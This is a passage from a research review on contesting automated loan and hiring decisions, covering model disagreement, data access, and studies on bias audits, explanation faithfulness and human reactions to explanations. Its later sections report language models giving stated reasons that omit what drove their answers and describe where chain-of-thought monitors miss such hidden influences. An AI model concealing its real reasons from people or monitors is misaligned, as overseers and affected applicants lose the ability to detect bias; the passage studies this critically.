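In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) use the same measure, which they call the conflict ratio. They argue that developers could use it to meet the AI Act's requirement to provide information about accuracy for "specific persons". The Act directs this information to authorities and deployers, so the loan officer might see the ratio but the applicant would have no right to it.

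The amount of disagreement also depends on how the developer looks for it. In one experiment by Frohnapfel and colleagues, half of the cases had outcomes that were, by design, as random as a coin toss. Comparing models trained on the same records mostly failed to reveal this, while comparing 200 models trained on resampled records gave a result close to the truth. The researchers also counted a model as comparable if its accuracy was within ten percentage points of the best, which is generous. A stricter limit would probably have reduced the disagreement.

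Similarly accurate models may disagree about individuals less in practice than theory allows. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate the risk of reoffending. Using records of about 17,500 releases, they found that many similarly accurate models did not disagree severely about individuals. For the remaining conflicts, they propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the models assigns. A bank that copied this policy would approve anyone whom at least one good model approved. No applicant would then be rejected merely because of which good model the bank chose, but the bank would probably make more bad loans.

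### Wrong data and neglected evidence

Incorrect feature values give an applicant a much stronger case. If she proves that the default isn't hers, the model approves her once the bank removes it, and the model is right about the corrected file, the refusal was epistemically incorrect. The bank can hardly dispute the model's new result, since it relies on the same model for everyone else. To make this case, she needs to see her data and find out what the model would do with the correction. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to have "what-if" access, which would let them try a limited number of alternative inputs.

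Overruling evidence consists of facts that the model did not consider and that would have changed the decision. A student accused of cheating might produce her handwritten drafts, and the loan applicant might produce the record of a loan she repaid abroad. Either can accept that the model was right given the facts it had and still argue that a decision should rest on all the available evidence.

Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a proof that ideal predictions from more evidence never lead to more mistakes, on average, than ideal predictions from less. As it stands, the proof works for a threshold of 50 per cent. A bank that requires an 80 per cent chance of repayment is in effect treating a bad loan as four times as bad as refusing a good borrower, and this changes the result. Suppose 200 applicants each seem 82 per cent likely to repay. The bank approves them all, and 36 default.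 New evidence then divides them into 100 people at 79 per cent and 100 at 85 per cent. The bank now refuses the first group, 79 of whom would have repaid, and approves the second, 15 of whom default. Mistakes have risen from 36 to 94, although their weighted total has fallen from 144 (36 × 4) to 139 (79 + 15 × 4). So extra evidence serves the bank's aims, but it can leave good borrowers worse off as a group.

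An applicant who chooses what to submit will send only what helps her, and the officer has to allow for that. The bank also has no model that includes the foreign loan, so she has to argue for how much the loan should raise her chances, and Freiesleben and colleagues expect this to lead to a negotiation.

They find a basis for these measures in the GDPR. They take Article 22's right to express a point of view to include presenting overruling evidence. Under Recital 71, organisations should correct inaccurate data and keep the risk of error low, which supports showing people their data and telling them when equally good models give different results. They also read the right to explanation broadly enough to include what-if access.

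The legal argument for access is most convincing for personal data, because the binding Articles 15 and 16 of the GDPR already let people see and correct it. The argument is less convincing for letting people test how different inputs would change a decision, since in Dun & Bradstreet Austria the CJEU did not require even ready-made counterfactuals. It is weakest for disclosing disagreement between models, where it rests mainly on a recital.

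### Letting people question the model

This framework does not cover discrimination, because the law treats it as wrong whatever the bank's aims are. The counterfactual "If you were a man, we would have approved the loan" is no evidence of whether the applicant will repay, but it gives her strong grounds to challenge the refusal. Huang and Grote argue that she should be able to use it even if her sex was not the main reason for the refusal and some smaller change would also have reversed the decision.

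It is hard for her to obtain. A model might still refuse her if only her race or only her sex were changed, but approve her if she were a white man. To rule out discrimination, somebody has to test every combination of suspect traits. Three traits have seven combinations, and ten have 1,023.

Counterfactuals can also fail to show that a generally sound pattern does not fit the person. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital whose model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue. Vegan diets often contain little iron, so the prediction is reasonable for most vegans. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. If the hospital tells him that his diet made the difference, he can object, but only if he knows enough medicine to connect the explanation to his disorder. If it tells him instead that a younger person would have been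 at lower risk, the explanation gives him no basis for objecting.

They propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a case worker. The applicant knows her own circumstances, and the case worker knows which of them are likely to matter, much as a doctor knows what to ask a patient with an unexplained headache.

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart 2026) describes a similar scheme in more detail. People could query the version of the model that made the decision up to 50 times. In Stewart's example, Maria, aged 58, scores 0.42 in an automated hiring screen with a pass mark of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference.

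Stewart also collected 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions. In those that had ended, people who obtained evidence about the system won 101 out of 109, and people who obtained none won 1 out of 11. How well the organisation had explained itself made almost no difference. These figures do not test the query scheme. As Stewart acknowledges, they also cannot show that access to evidence causes people to win, because lawyers take on strong cases and people with strong cases are more likely to obtain evidence. One researcher did all the coding. In borderline cases, the researcher counted plaintiffs as having some access if they could make a specific, testable claim, which is easier for people with good cases.

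### Gaming, privacy and trade secrets

Queries could help applicants game the model. An applicant might discover that closing an unused credit card raises her score, and close it without becoming any more likely to repay. Huang and Grote add that privileged people are better placed to exploit such knowledge, so gaming could worsen inequality. Stewart replies that people would get queries only after a refusal, and that 50 are too few to map a complicated model. Fifty are too few for one person, but 1,000 refused applicants who shared their results would have 50,000.

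The bank could also behave better during a test than it normally does, as it could in an audit. Stewart compares this to cheating in vehicle emissions tests and wants regulators to make unannounced checks.

Privacy and trade secrets are also reasons to limit the number of queries. With enough answers, an outsider could rebuild the model or infer sensitive facts about the people whose records trained it. Wachter and colleagues say that counterfactuals disclose little about a model or other customers, but they had in mind a handful of statements that the bank selects. When applicants choose the questions, the answers are more useful to them but also reveal more to competitors.

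Freiesleben and colleagues accept that their proposals would be expensive, and suggest that a bank that can't afford to support challenges perhaps shouldn't automate the decision. But the expense varies. Measuring disagreement requires training many models, and considering overruling evidence takes staff time. Showing an applicant her own file costs little, reveals no one else's data, and is enough to expose the stranger's default.

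## Tests of whether language models' stated reasons reveal bias

The bank's scoring model produces only a number, so the bank needs a method such as LIME or SHAP to explain that number. Suppose the bank replaces the scoring model with a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, which reads the application and writes a decision. Taylor compared asking a model for its reasons to asking a cloud why it rained, but a language model can answer. If the loan officer asks it for reasons, it will produce a fluent paragraph about the applicant's debts and short credit history. Many recent models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

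A language model that explains its decision can explain the opposite decision just as fluently. If the explanation cites an applicant's debts when her postcode was the deciding factor, she may be worse off than with no explanation, because she will stop looking for the real cause.

### How to test a stated reason

A model's stated reasons are faithful if they are the reasons that produced its answer. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, distinguish unfaithful explanations that are incomplete, because they leave out something that influenced the answer, from those that are unsound, because they cite something that did not. If discrimination influenced an answer and the explanation doesn't mention it, the explanation is incomplete.

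Because reading an explanation alone cannot reveal what it omits, researchers change one fact in the input, keep the rest the same, and check whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions that fact. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, whether a compassionate 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman who was good at solving problems was better qualified to be a nurse. Across 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74 per cent of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' sexes, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 per cent of the time. The explanations cited skills, traits and age, but never gender.

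Changing an applicant's gender and rerunning the application once is a weak test of bias, because most language models give varying answers to the same input. Suppose a bank's model approves a woman's application in 60 per cent of runs and would approve an otherwise identical man's in 75 per cent. If the bank runs each version once, the two results will match 55 per cent of the time, despite the 15-point gap. A matching result therefore gives her almost no evidence of equal treatment unless the bank repeats the test many times.

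### Audits of current models

The newest audits mostly find little bias. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) had two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, score 572 CVs before and after adding a name or a stated gender, ethnicity or region of origin. Neither model's scores changed by a statistically significant amount. But when the researchers reran the unchanged CVs, an average run left out about 30 per cent of the candidates on Luna's usual five-person shortlists and 18 per cent of those on Sol's. Ul Haq and colleagues warn that this much instability could hide a real bias. It is also unfair in itself to a candidate who misses the shortlist because of which run the employer used.

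Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients who differed only in name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a reliable difference after correction for the number of comparisons. The models described the plainest requests as fairness tests 89 per cent of the time, but did so only 2 per cent of the time when the requests hid the comparison among candidates of varying quality. The rankings from these hidden comparisons also showed no demographic effect, which suggests that the models did not avoid bias merely because the test was obvious. Being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any demographic difference the researchers measured.

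Two other audits had similar results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) found no reliable difference in any of 1,386 comparisons across 17 models, though this smaller study could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions. The choice of model and settings mattered far more, with the same white male patient getting the high opioid dose in 6 to 93 per cent of responses. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) found little or no bias by name in four models that screened résumés, but found that the models' justifications often did not match their decisions.

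These results are encouraging about the models' decisions but reveal much less about their stated reasons, because Vohra and Ravikiran, like Ul Haq and colleagues, collected scores and choices rather than explanations. A name is also a weak signal, and Vohra and Ravikiran gave the models minimal instructions, whereas a real employer or bank might give more detailed ones.

### Influences that the text leaves out

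*Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) gave three models the same description of a patient with two weeks of headaches, blurred vision and morning nausea. In one part of the test, only a sentence giving the patient's ZIP code (the American postcode) varied. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash sent 75.1 per cent of patients from poorer areas to the emergency room, compared with 63.7 per cent from richer ones. The gap ran in the same direction in all six pairs of areas. None of 2,100 responses mentioned the ZIP code, location, income or cost. The other two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, showed no reliable effect.

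Wong accepts that Gemini's pattern could be defended, since poorer Americans often struggle to get a specialist's appointment and an emergency room has to treat them, but argues that these symptoms call for urgent assessment whoever has them, so the model was under-referring the rich. A ZIP code also describes an area rather than a person, and a patient can't correct an assumption that the response never mentions. The loan applicant faces the same problems with her postcode. Wong tested only one set of symptoms, and an instruction to ignore where patients live cut the gap to 5.8 points.

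In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for influences that models leave out of their stated reasons. Their program has one language model suggest facts that might affect a decision, writes two versions of each application that differ in one such fact, and compares the decisions. It reports an unmentioned influence if the fact reliably shifts decisions in one direction and the reasoning cites it in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where the decision flipped. They tested seven models, somewhat older than those in the latest audits, on hiring, loan and university admissions decisions.

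Claude Sonnet 4 refused one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In its reasoning, the model described the first applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem but said that good credit outweighed the same ratio for the second, and it did not cite religion in either case. Overall, the model approved minority-religion applicants 3.7 percentage points more often.

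Most of the unmentioned effects were between 2 and 6 points. Those involving gender favoured women and those involving race or ethnicity favoured minorities, so the people with a complaint would often be men or members of the majority. Arcuschin and colleagues call any systematic shift a "bias" and leave others to judge which shifts are unfair.

Their measure is generous to models because it counts a fact as mentioned even if the text brings it up only to dismiss it. Grok 4.1 Fast scored as the most open model partly because its reasoning on loans often mentioned an applicant's background and called it irrelevant. Calling the background irrelevant does not show that it had no effect on the decision.

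Sometimes a model's stated reasons reveal bias. *MIRAGE* (2026), an audit of anti-Muslim bias in six models, reports that 34.2 per cent of the reasoning that ended in a stereotyped answer openly appealed to some supposed statistic about the group. Finding such an appeal is good evidence of a problem, but finding nothing incriminating is much weaker evidence that there is none.

### Earlier tests with stereotypes and hints

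This line of research began in 2023, when Turpin and colleagues took ambiguous questions about pairs of people from an existing test of social bias and added weak evidence that could favour either person. According to Matton and colleagues, the models could cite this evidence in their explanations to rationalise a choice based on a stereotype.

Matton and colleagues reused the questions with later models and measured faithfulness as the correlation between how much each fact changed the answers and how often the explanations cited it. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asked which was incompetent. The men's wealth had a large effect on GPT-4o's answers (0.64 on the researchers' scale), but the explanations never cited it. The men's tasks had almost no effect (0.03), yet the explanations always cited them. The correlation was −0.34. When the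 question mentioned wealth, the model nearly always declined to choose and cited the question's ambiguity, but when wealth was removed, it frequently picked one of the men. The unstated influence was apparently the developer's safety training, and prejudice was not the main cause. An unfaithful explanation therefore does not always conceal discrimination.

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested models that write out their reasoning. They planted hints in multiple-choice questions, such as a suggestion that the user favoured one answer, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's choice. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 per cent. Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download and run, and got rates from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent.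 Faithfulness therefore varies widely between models, and a bank can't assume that its own model is as faithful as the best of them.

Young also searched for keywords that acknowledged a hint and found them in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning traces but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. An applicant would normally receive only the final answer, so a bank that keeps the reasoning on file may hold evidence she never sees.

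### Where written reasoning helps

Unfaithful reasoning can still expose faults. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) summarises research that found most leading models were fairly, though not perfectly, easy to monitor through their reasoning, and that models struggled to evade monitoring on tasks they could not do without written steps. If the bank's model has to add up the applicant's debts and writes down each sum, the loan officer can see that it counted one debt twice. But the model can favour certain postcodes without writing down any steps, so its reasoning may not reveal that bias.

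Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, tested whether the stated reasoning of seven models reveals bias. They added irrelevant details to tasks, such as a patient's remark that Mercury was in retrograde, and kept the cases where a detail reliably shifted a rating. A second model, told which detail to look for, then read the reasoning and detected the influence in 46 per cent of the hiring cases and 42 per cent of the medical ones.

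In a separate test with everyday choices, such as which airline to book, the researchers split the irrelevant fact into a chain of facts that the model had to connect. The monitor's detection rate rose from 12 to 51 per cent. This supports the argument from written steps, but the monitor still missed about half the cases, and the strongest models needed longer chains before they had to write anything down.

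When the researchers told the models to concentrate on substance and set aside extraneous context, detection fell to 9 per cent for hiring and 5 per cent for medicine, even among cases where the details still shifted the ratings. This was partly because the reasoning mentioned a detail and then dismissed it. If a bank told its model to ignore postcodes, the instruction might change the model's explanations more than its decisions.

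### Looking inside the model

Researchers who can inspect a model's internal calculations do not have to rely on what it writes. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models résumés that differed only in signs of race or gender. With simple instructions that included a warning against bias, the models treated the candidates almost equally. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or a rule to accept only the top 10 per cent, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, in favour of Black and female candidates. This result is a reason for caution about audits that found little bias using minimal instructions.

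One study examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision flipped with the candidate's apparent race or gender. The model's written reasoning never acknowledged either factor.

Karvonen and Marks then worked on four models whose internals they could edit. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. They averaged these for texts with white-sounding names and for texts with Black-sounding names, and used the difference to find a direction, in effect a scale on which the two groups score differently. Suppose one group averages 3 on this scale and the other −1. The edit moves every application to the midpoint, 1, so the groups no longer differ on that scale. They did the same for gender.

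Bias fell below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was a proxy, membership of a college's alumni network. Comparing decisions can show that mentioning a historically Black college changes the result, but not whether the model is responding to race or to the college's prestige. Because an edit built from names removed much of the effect, race probably accounted for a large part of it. An investigator could ask the same question about the bank's use of postcodes.

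The method can't yet certify that a model is fair. Karvonen and Marks compared only Black candidates with white ones and men with women, and a model may represent a trait in ways that one direction doesn't capture. A bank that rents a model over the internet usually can't inspect its activations. The edit also lowered one model's score on a general knowledge test by 3.7 points. The evidence that the edit worked came from comparing decisions on altered résumés, so checking the method still required testing the models' outputs.

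### What a stated reason needs alongside it

A language model's stated reasons can help an applicant contest some errors. If the reasons include debts of €20,000 but she owes only €10,000, she knows what to correct, whether or not the debts decided the outcome. But the stated reasons can't rule out that her sex or postcode made a difference.

This matters for the American rule that lenders must give reasons for a refusal, which Congress adopted partly to discourage discrimination. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that the rule can do this only if the reasons are faithful, because a lender could otherwise give an innocuous reason for a discriminatory refusal. The official commentary also forbids lenders to leave out any principal reason. A lender that passes on a language model's explanation without checking it could unknowingly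 violate that prohibition.

Requiring a model to give reasons also does not reliably make its decisions fairer. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) reports that when researchers asked 18 models for a rationale in hiring, bias fell in some and rose in others. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) similarly finds that reasoning before answering resolves some biases but creates more. In one of Karvonen and Marks's tests, written reasoning removed a racial gap, but the gap returned when the instructions demanded high selectivity.

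A bank that offers stated reasons as evidence of fairness has to test them. It should use the system exactly as deployed, with the same model and instructions, and vary sex, name and postcode across many real applications. It should run each version repeatedly, compare the differences between versions with those between reruns of an unchanged application, and check whether the stated reasons mention the details that changed the decisions. It also needs the actual approval rates for each group, since this test covers only the facts that somebody thought to alter.

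Luo and colleagues propose changing the decision to fit the reasons. Their program asks a model for an answer and an explanation, deletes from the input every fact that the explanation did not credit, and asks again. On questions with planted hints, this raised the correlation between what influenced the answers and what the explanations cited from 0.27 to 0.87 for one small model and from 0.34 to 0.92 for another. The method also makes a model's stated reasons constrain what happens next, which Peters found only in people. If the first explanation of the loan refusal cited only income and debts, the model would make its second decision without the postcode. The method fails if the program misjudges which facts the explanation credited, or if a remaining fact, such as the name of a local employer, reveals where the applicant lives.

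## Experiments on explanations and fairness

A researcher can rerun a model thousands of times to check whether its explanations leave something out, but a loan officer sees one application and one explanation, and an applicant sees only her own. Whether explanations make lending fairer therefore also depends on how loan officers and applicants interpret them, which researchers have studied in experiments.

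Suppose the bank starts attaching explanations to its model's scores. Applicants might then feel more fairly treated, officers might notice that the model is unfair to women, and the officers' own decisions might become fairer. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, an applicant can feel fairly treated by a biased bank, and an officer can notice a bias and still follow the model. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) point out in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* that most research on explanations and fairness has measured only how fair people think a system is. Yet people often recommend explanations by claiming that they make decisions fairer.

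### Feeling fairly treated

Workplace psychologists divide perceived fairness into several parts. Two of these are people's sense that the procedure was fair and their sense that they received adequate information about it, called informational fairness.

Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022), in *There Is Not Enough Information*, asked people about an automated loan system and randomly varied how much they told each person about it. The explanations covered the relevant factors, the importance of each factor, and counterfactuals, and some groups received everything another group did plus more. More information led to higher ratings of informational fairness, and people who gave higher ratings also tended to find the system more trustworthy. Participants wanted explanations to be consistent with one another, to show whether an increase in a factor such as income always helps, and to give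 advice they could act on.

*A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021) measures informational fairness partly by asking people whether they received enough information to judge if the procedures "are fair or unfair". People can therefore give a high rating to a system they think is unfair. For example, an applicant who has learned that her postcode counted against her should strongly agree that she received enough information, even if she is furious about what she learned.

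Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, separated the effect of explanations from those of other safeguards. They showed 267 people a fictional loan process, for either a holiday (low stakes) or a home (high stakes). The descriptions varied in whether they included an explanation, human oversight of the algorithm's decisions, and a right to contest the outcome. Explanations raised perceived informational fairness, and the right to contest raised perceived procedural fairness. Neither human oversight nor the size of the stakes had a detectable effect on either kind. People who perceived more fairness of either kind also tended to rate the process as fairer overall.

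The EU expert group wanted explanations so that people could contest decisions, and in this experiment the chance to contest itself made the procedure seem fairer. But the participants only read about that chance and never used it, and even those who had it sometimes rated their voice in the process and their influence on the result poorly. Yurrita and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Vaccaro and colleagues in which none of the appeal procedures tested made people see decisions as fairer. Human oversight may have had little effect because people saw drawbacks in it as well as benefits. Some of the data suggested that adding a person made the process seem less consistent and more open to bias.

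*Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Yurrita, 2023) concludes that researchers should study how explanations help people contest decisions, rather than study explanations as ends in themselves. To serve that purpose, an explanation would have to cover why an organisation developed and deployed the system. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) examines what people want in order to contest a decision. They asked for cooperation in making sense of the decision, support in challenging it, and a proper account of who was responsible, little of which a list of feature attributions provides.

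People's sense of fairness also differs from the usual statistics. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 85 people, recruited mostly through university mailing lists and data science groups. In one question, a cancer detector trained only on patients of Race A was right 88 per cent of the time, and one trained only on patients of Race B was right 78 per cent of the time. Participants then rated three versions of a combined system. The first was right for 88 per cent of both groups, the second for 83 per cent of both, and the third for 88 per cent of Race A and 78 per cent of Race B.

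When such questions gave equal figures for the two groups, or no figures, participants preferred systems that performed equally well for both. When the figures differed, they tended to judge the system that kept the gap as fairer, even though one of the alternatives would have helped Race B without making Race A worse off. Their ratings also depended on what they thought had caused the gap. Their judgments changed in response to information about groups and training data, none of which described how a model worked. The result is also a reason not to use perceived fairness as a substitute for measuring how a system treats each group.

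### Noticing an unfair model

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that hardly anyone would defend if they knew how it worked. It predicts that every Black man will fail the American bar exam and that everybody else will pass. Because most candidates in the data did pass, the model was still right 93.7 per cent of the time. (A model that passed everyone would have been right 94.8 per cent of the time.)

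In the experiment, 83 people recruited online each saw the model's predictions for eight candidates and judged whether each candidate would pass the exam. One group saw the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on who had built the model. Another group also saw statistics about the model's accuracy. A third saw all this plus charts of how the candidate compared with others and short profiles of three similar candidates. All the information was correct, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and sex. The profiles of similar candidates showed their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped to hide that the model would predict failure for any Black man.

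The people with the most information agreed with the model 82.6 per cent of the time, compared with 69.5 per cent for the others. Their average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 in the group with the least information. In that group, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Nobody fully worked out the rule, and only three people worked out part of it.

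With fewer than 30 people in each group, the exact percentages could easily have come out differently. Ratings of racial fairness differed significantly between the groups, but ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not. Correll and colleagues also chose the information because it was irrelevant. A feature attribution would have put race and sex at the top, and many more people would probably have seen the problem. The experiment therefore shows that accurate information can reassure people about a question it doesn't address, not that explanations in general hide bias. A bank could fairwash its model this way without making a false statement, and perhaps without meaning to, by giving its officers a crowded dashboard.

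Relevant information had the opposite effect in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025), which reports surveys of 818 people, most of them not experts. They saw seven decisions by a loan model that favoured men, including those for a man and a woman who differed only in sex but got different results. Different participants saw different kinds of explanation, including LIME, SHAP and Anchors.

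Across the standard explanation methods, people who understood the model better trusted it less. The correlation was −0.28, so understanding explained only about 8 per cent of the variation in trust. Perceived bias accounted for almost all of this link. People who understood the model better were more likely to see it as biased, and people who saw it as biased trusted it less. The loss of trust was warranted, but the finding conflicts with the hope in much official guidance that explanations will build trust.

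Kaufman and colleagues then ran three controlled experiments to test whether these links were causal.

- Adding explicit figures to a chart that had left people to infer the importance of each input improved their understanding, made them somewhat more likely to see bias, and lowered their trust.
- Replacing the biased model with a fairer one, while keeping the style of explanation, reduced perceived bias and raised trust.
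- Making the explanation of the biased model more complicated also reduced perceived bias and raised trust, although the model was as biased as before and people understood it almost as well.

The last result is troubling because a bank could choose the more complicated display. Participants also trusted the model considerably more when they thought it would give them a loan. Some called even the fairer model discriminatory because its inputs included sex and age. They seem to have judged fairness partly by looking for words like "sex" and "age" in the explanation, which works only if the model uses the protected trait directly.

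Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested what happens when a model uses a proxy for gender instead of gender itself. They took real loans from an American lending website and gave each borrower a made-up gender, with women less likely to have repaid on time. One model used the borrower's gender. Another used the borrower's university, and some of the universities were women's colleges. The 350 participants saw the model's prediction for each applicant and judged whether the applicant would repay. Some also saw how much each input had contributed to the prediction.

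The explanations made people more likely to recognise that the model was unfair when gender was an input, but made no significant difference when university was the input. As with the applicant's postcode, the attribution showed the proxy but not what it stood for.

### Making fairer decisions

Goyal and colleagues also measured how equally participants themselves treated women and men, by dividing the approval rate for women by the rate for men. The model approved 40 per cent of women and 60 per cent of men, a ratio of 0.67. Participants' decisions were more equal than the model's in every condition, but explanations brought them closer to the model's. Participants approved fewer women when they saw explanations, whether the model used gender or university. Those whose explanations showed the model using gender followed its bias more closely, even though they recognised it more often.

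Goyal and colleagues suggest that the explanations helped people rationalise the model's predictions. Participants' comments give this some support. Without explanations, participants judged universities by their own ideas of prestige, but with explanations, some wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". Goyal and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which explanations of a biased model made people's decisions less fair even after the model and its explanations were taken away.

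How bad this is depends on the standard of fairness. In the altered data, 40 per cent of women and 60 per cent of men repaid on time, the same as the model's approval rates. Explanations made participants more accurate when judged against these data, as one would expect if they followed the model more. Someone who thinks approvals should track repayments might see no problem. However, the researchers meant the data to represent a history of discrimination, and in that case decisions that agree with the data continue the discrimination.

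The experiment by Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl shows more precisely how an explanation changes what people do. They asked 600 people to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each person was a professor or a teacher, with a recommendation from an AI system each time. The system was wrong in six cases, always in line with gender stereotypes, recommending "teacher" for women who were professors and "professor" for men who were teachers.

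One group saw only the recommendations. A second also saw highlighted words about the job, such as "research", and a third saw highlighted words associated with gender, such as "husband". The highlighting came from two real models that used different vocabularies but gave the same 14 recommendations. People judged fairness by the vocabulary, rating the model with job-related words 3.53 out of 5 and the one with gendered words 2.54.

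Participants who saw gendered words overrode the system more often than those who saw job-related ones. Overriding increased as perceived fairness fell, from 31 per cent of recommendations among participants who thought the system fairest to 52 per cent among those who thought it least fair. But participants rejected correct recommendations as well as incorrect ones. Accuracy was 59.5 per cent without explanations, 56.9 per cent with job-related words and 58.0 per cent with gendered words, and these differences were not statistically significant. Always following the system would have produced an accuracy of 57.1 per cent.

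Even so, gendered highlighting greatly narrowed one measure of unfairness, the gap between how often people mistook women and men professors for teachers. Without explanations, they mistook 41.3 per cent of the women and 21.9 per cent of the men, a gap of about 19 points. Gendered highlighting cut the gap to 9.7 points because participants made the mistake less often with women and more often with men. Highlighting job-related words widened the gap, because people then followed more of the stereotyped recommendations for men.

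So an officer at the bank who sees "sex" in an explanation may start approving more women without getting any better at telling which of them will repay. If the model is biased against women, that might be an improvement. But if the model uses sex to correct an unfairness, as in Deck and colleagues' college example, an officer who overrides it because it uses sex would bring the unfairness back.

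### Telling people about the bias

After participants had judged ten applications, Goyal and colleagues told them that the model was biased. Its approval rate for women was about 65 per cent of its rate for men, below the 80 per cent threshold in American discrimination law. Some participants in the university conditions also saw a chart of which universities had mostly women students, while the rest learned only that models can discriminate through proxies. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

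Where the model used university, people who had explanations approved more women after the disclosure, and the ratio of women's to men's approvals rose, with or without the chart. Those who saw the chart also recognised the unfairness more often. Without explanations, people who saw both the chart and the bias figure thought the model less fair but did not significantly change their decisions, perhaps because they couldn't tell how the university had affected a given prediction. Where the model used gender, people with explanations also approved more women after the disclosure, but the ratio did not rise significantly.

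People who had both explanations and disclosures recognised unfairness more often than people who had neither, but their decisions were not significantly fairer. The disclosures seem mostly to have undone the harm the explanations caused. The study had no group that went on to the second ten applications without a disclosure, so practice may account for some of the change. A few participants were unmoved by the disclosures, including one who wrote that if the AI was discriminating, "it probably has a good reason to".

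*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tests a warning about AI bias that appears alongside each decision. The 48 participants granted or denied parole to people whose profiles came from the COMPAS data, which the researchers had altered so that reoffending was equally common among Black and white candidates and among men and women. Each participant decided some cases alone, some with AI advice, and some with AI advice plus a chart showing how biased the AI was, in which direction, and which inputs were responsible.

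The experiment used no real model. The researchers set the advice to be right half the time for every group and generated the bias charts with random numbers. The experiment can therefore test how people react to a warning, but not whether a warning about a real model would help them correct its mistakes.

Daish and colleagues report that the charts significantly reduced both racial and sex bias compared with unaided judgement. In their summary they describe the improvement over the balanced AI advice as marginal, though their conclusion makes a stronger claim. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60 per cent throughout. When participants denied parole, they were right 63 per cent of the time with the charts and 45 per cent of the time alone. Participants also found the system harder to use.

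The reduction in bias is doubtful because of how the researchers measured it. They took the absolute difference between each participant's parole denial rates for Black and white candidates. The average difference was 27 points for people deciding alone, 19 with AI advice and 14 with the charts. But participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with charts. Someone who decides only four cases from each group will often deny parole at different rates by chance, since a single decision moves a group's rate by 25 points. With the charts, participants decided 16 cases from each group, so a single decision moved the rate by only about 6 points.

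An unbiased judge who denied parole at random in half of all cases would show average gaps of about 27, 20 and 14 points, almost the same as the reported figures. The researchers ran a simulation before the study and concluded that the unequal numbers would not matter significantly, but the gaps shrank about as much as they would have if the warnings had had no effect.

| Study | Sample | Design | Outcome measured | Result |
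|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yurrita and colleagues | 267 people online | Loan process with or without explanation, human oversight and a right to contest | Perceived fairness | Explanation raised informational fairness; the right to contest raised procedural fairness |
| Tong and colleagues | 85 people, many with technical backgrounds | Ratings of cancer detectors for two racial groups | Perceived fairness | Equal accuracy did not always seem fairest |
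| Correll and colleagues | 83 people online | Three amounts of irrelevant information about a racist and sexist model | Noticing; agreement; trust | More information, more agreement and trust |
| Kaufman and colleagues | 818 people online | Different explanations of a sexist loan model | Understanding; noticing; trust | Better understanding, more perceived bias and less trust |
| Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl | 600 people online | Job-related, gendered or no highlighting | Perceived fairness; fairness and accuracy of decisions | Gendered words led to more overrides, right and wrong alike |
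| Goyal and colleagues | 350 people online | Bias through gender or university; explanations; disclosures | Noticing; fairness and accuracy of decisions | Explanations exposed only the open bias and made decisions less equal; disclosures partly reversed this |
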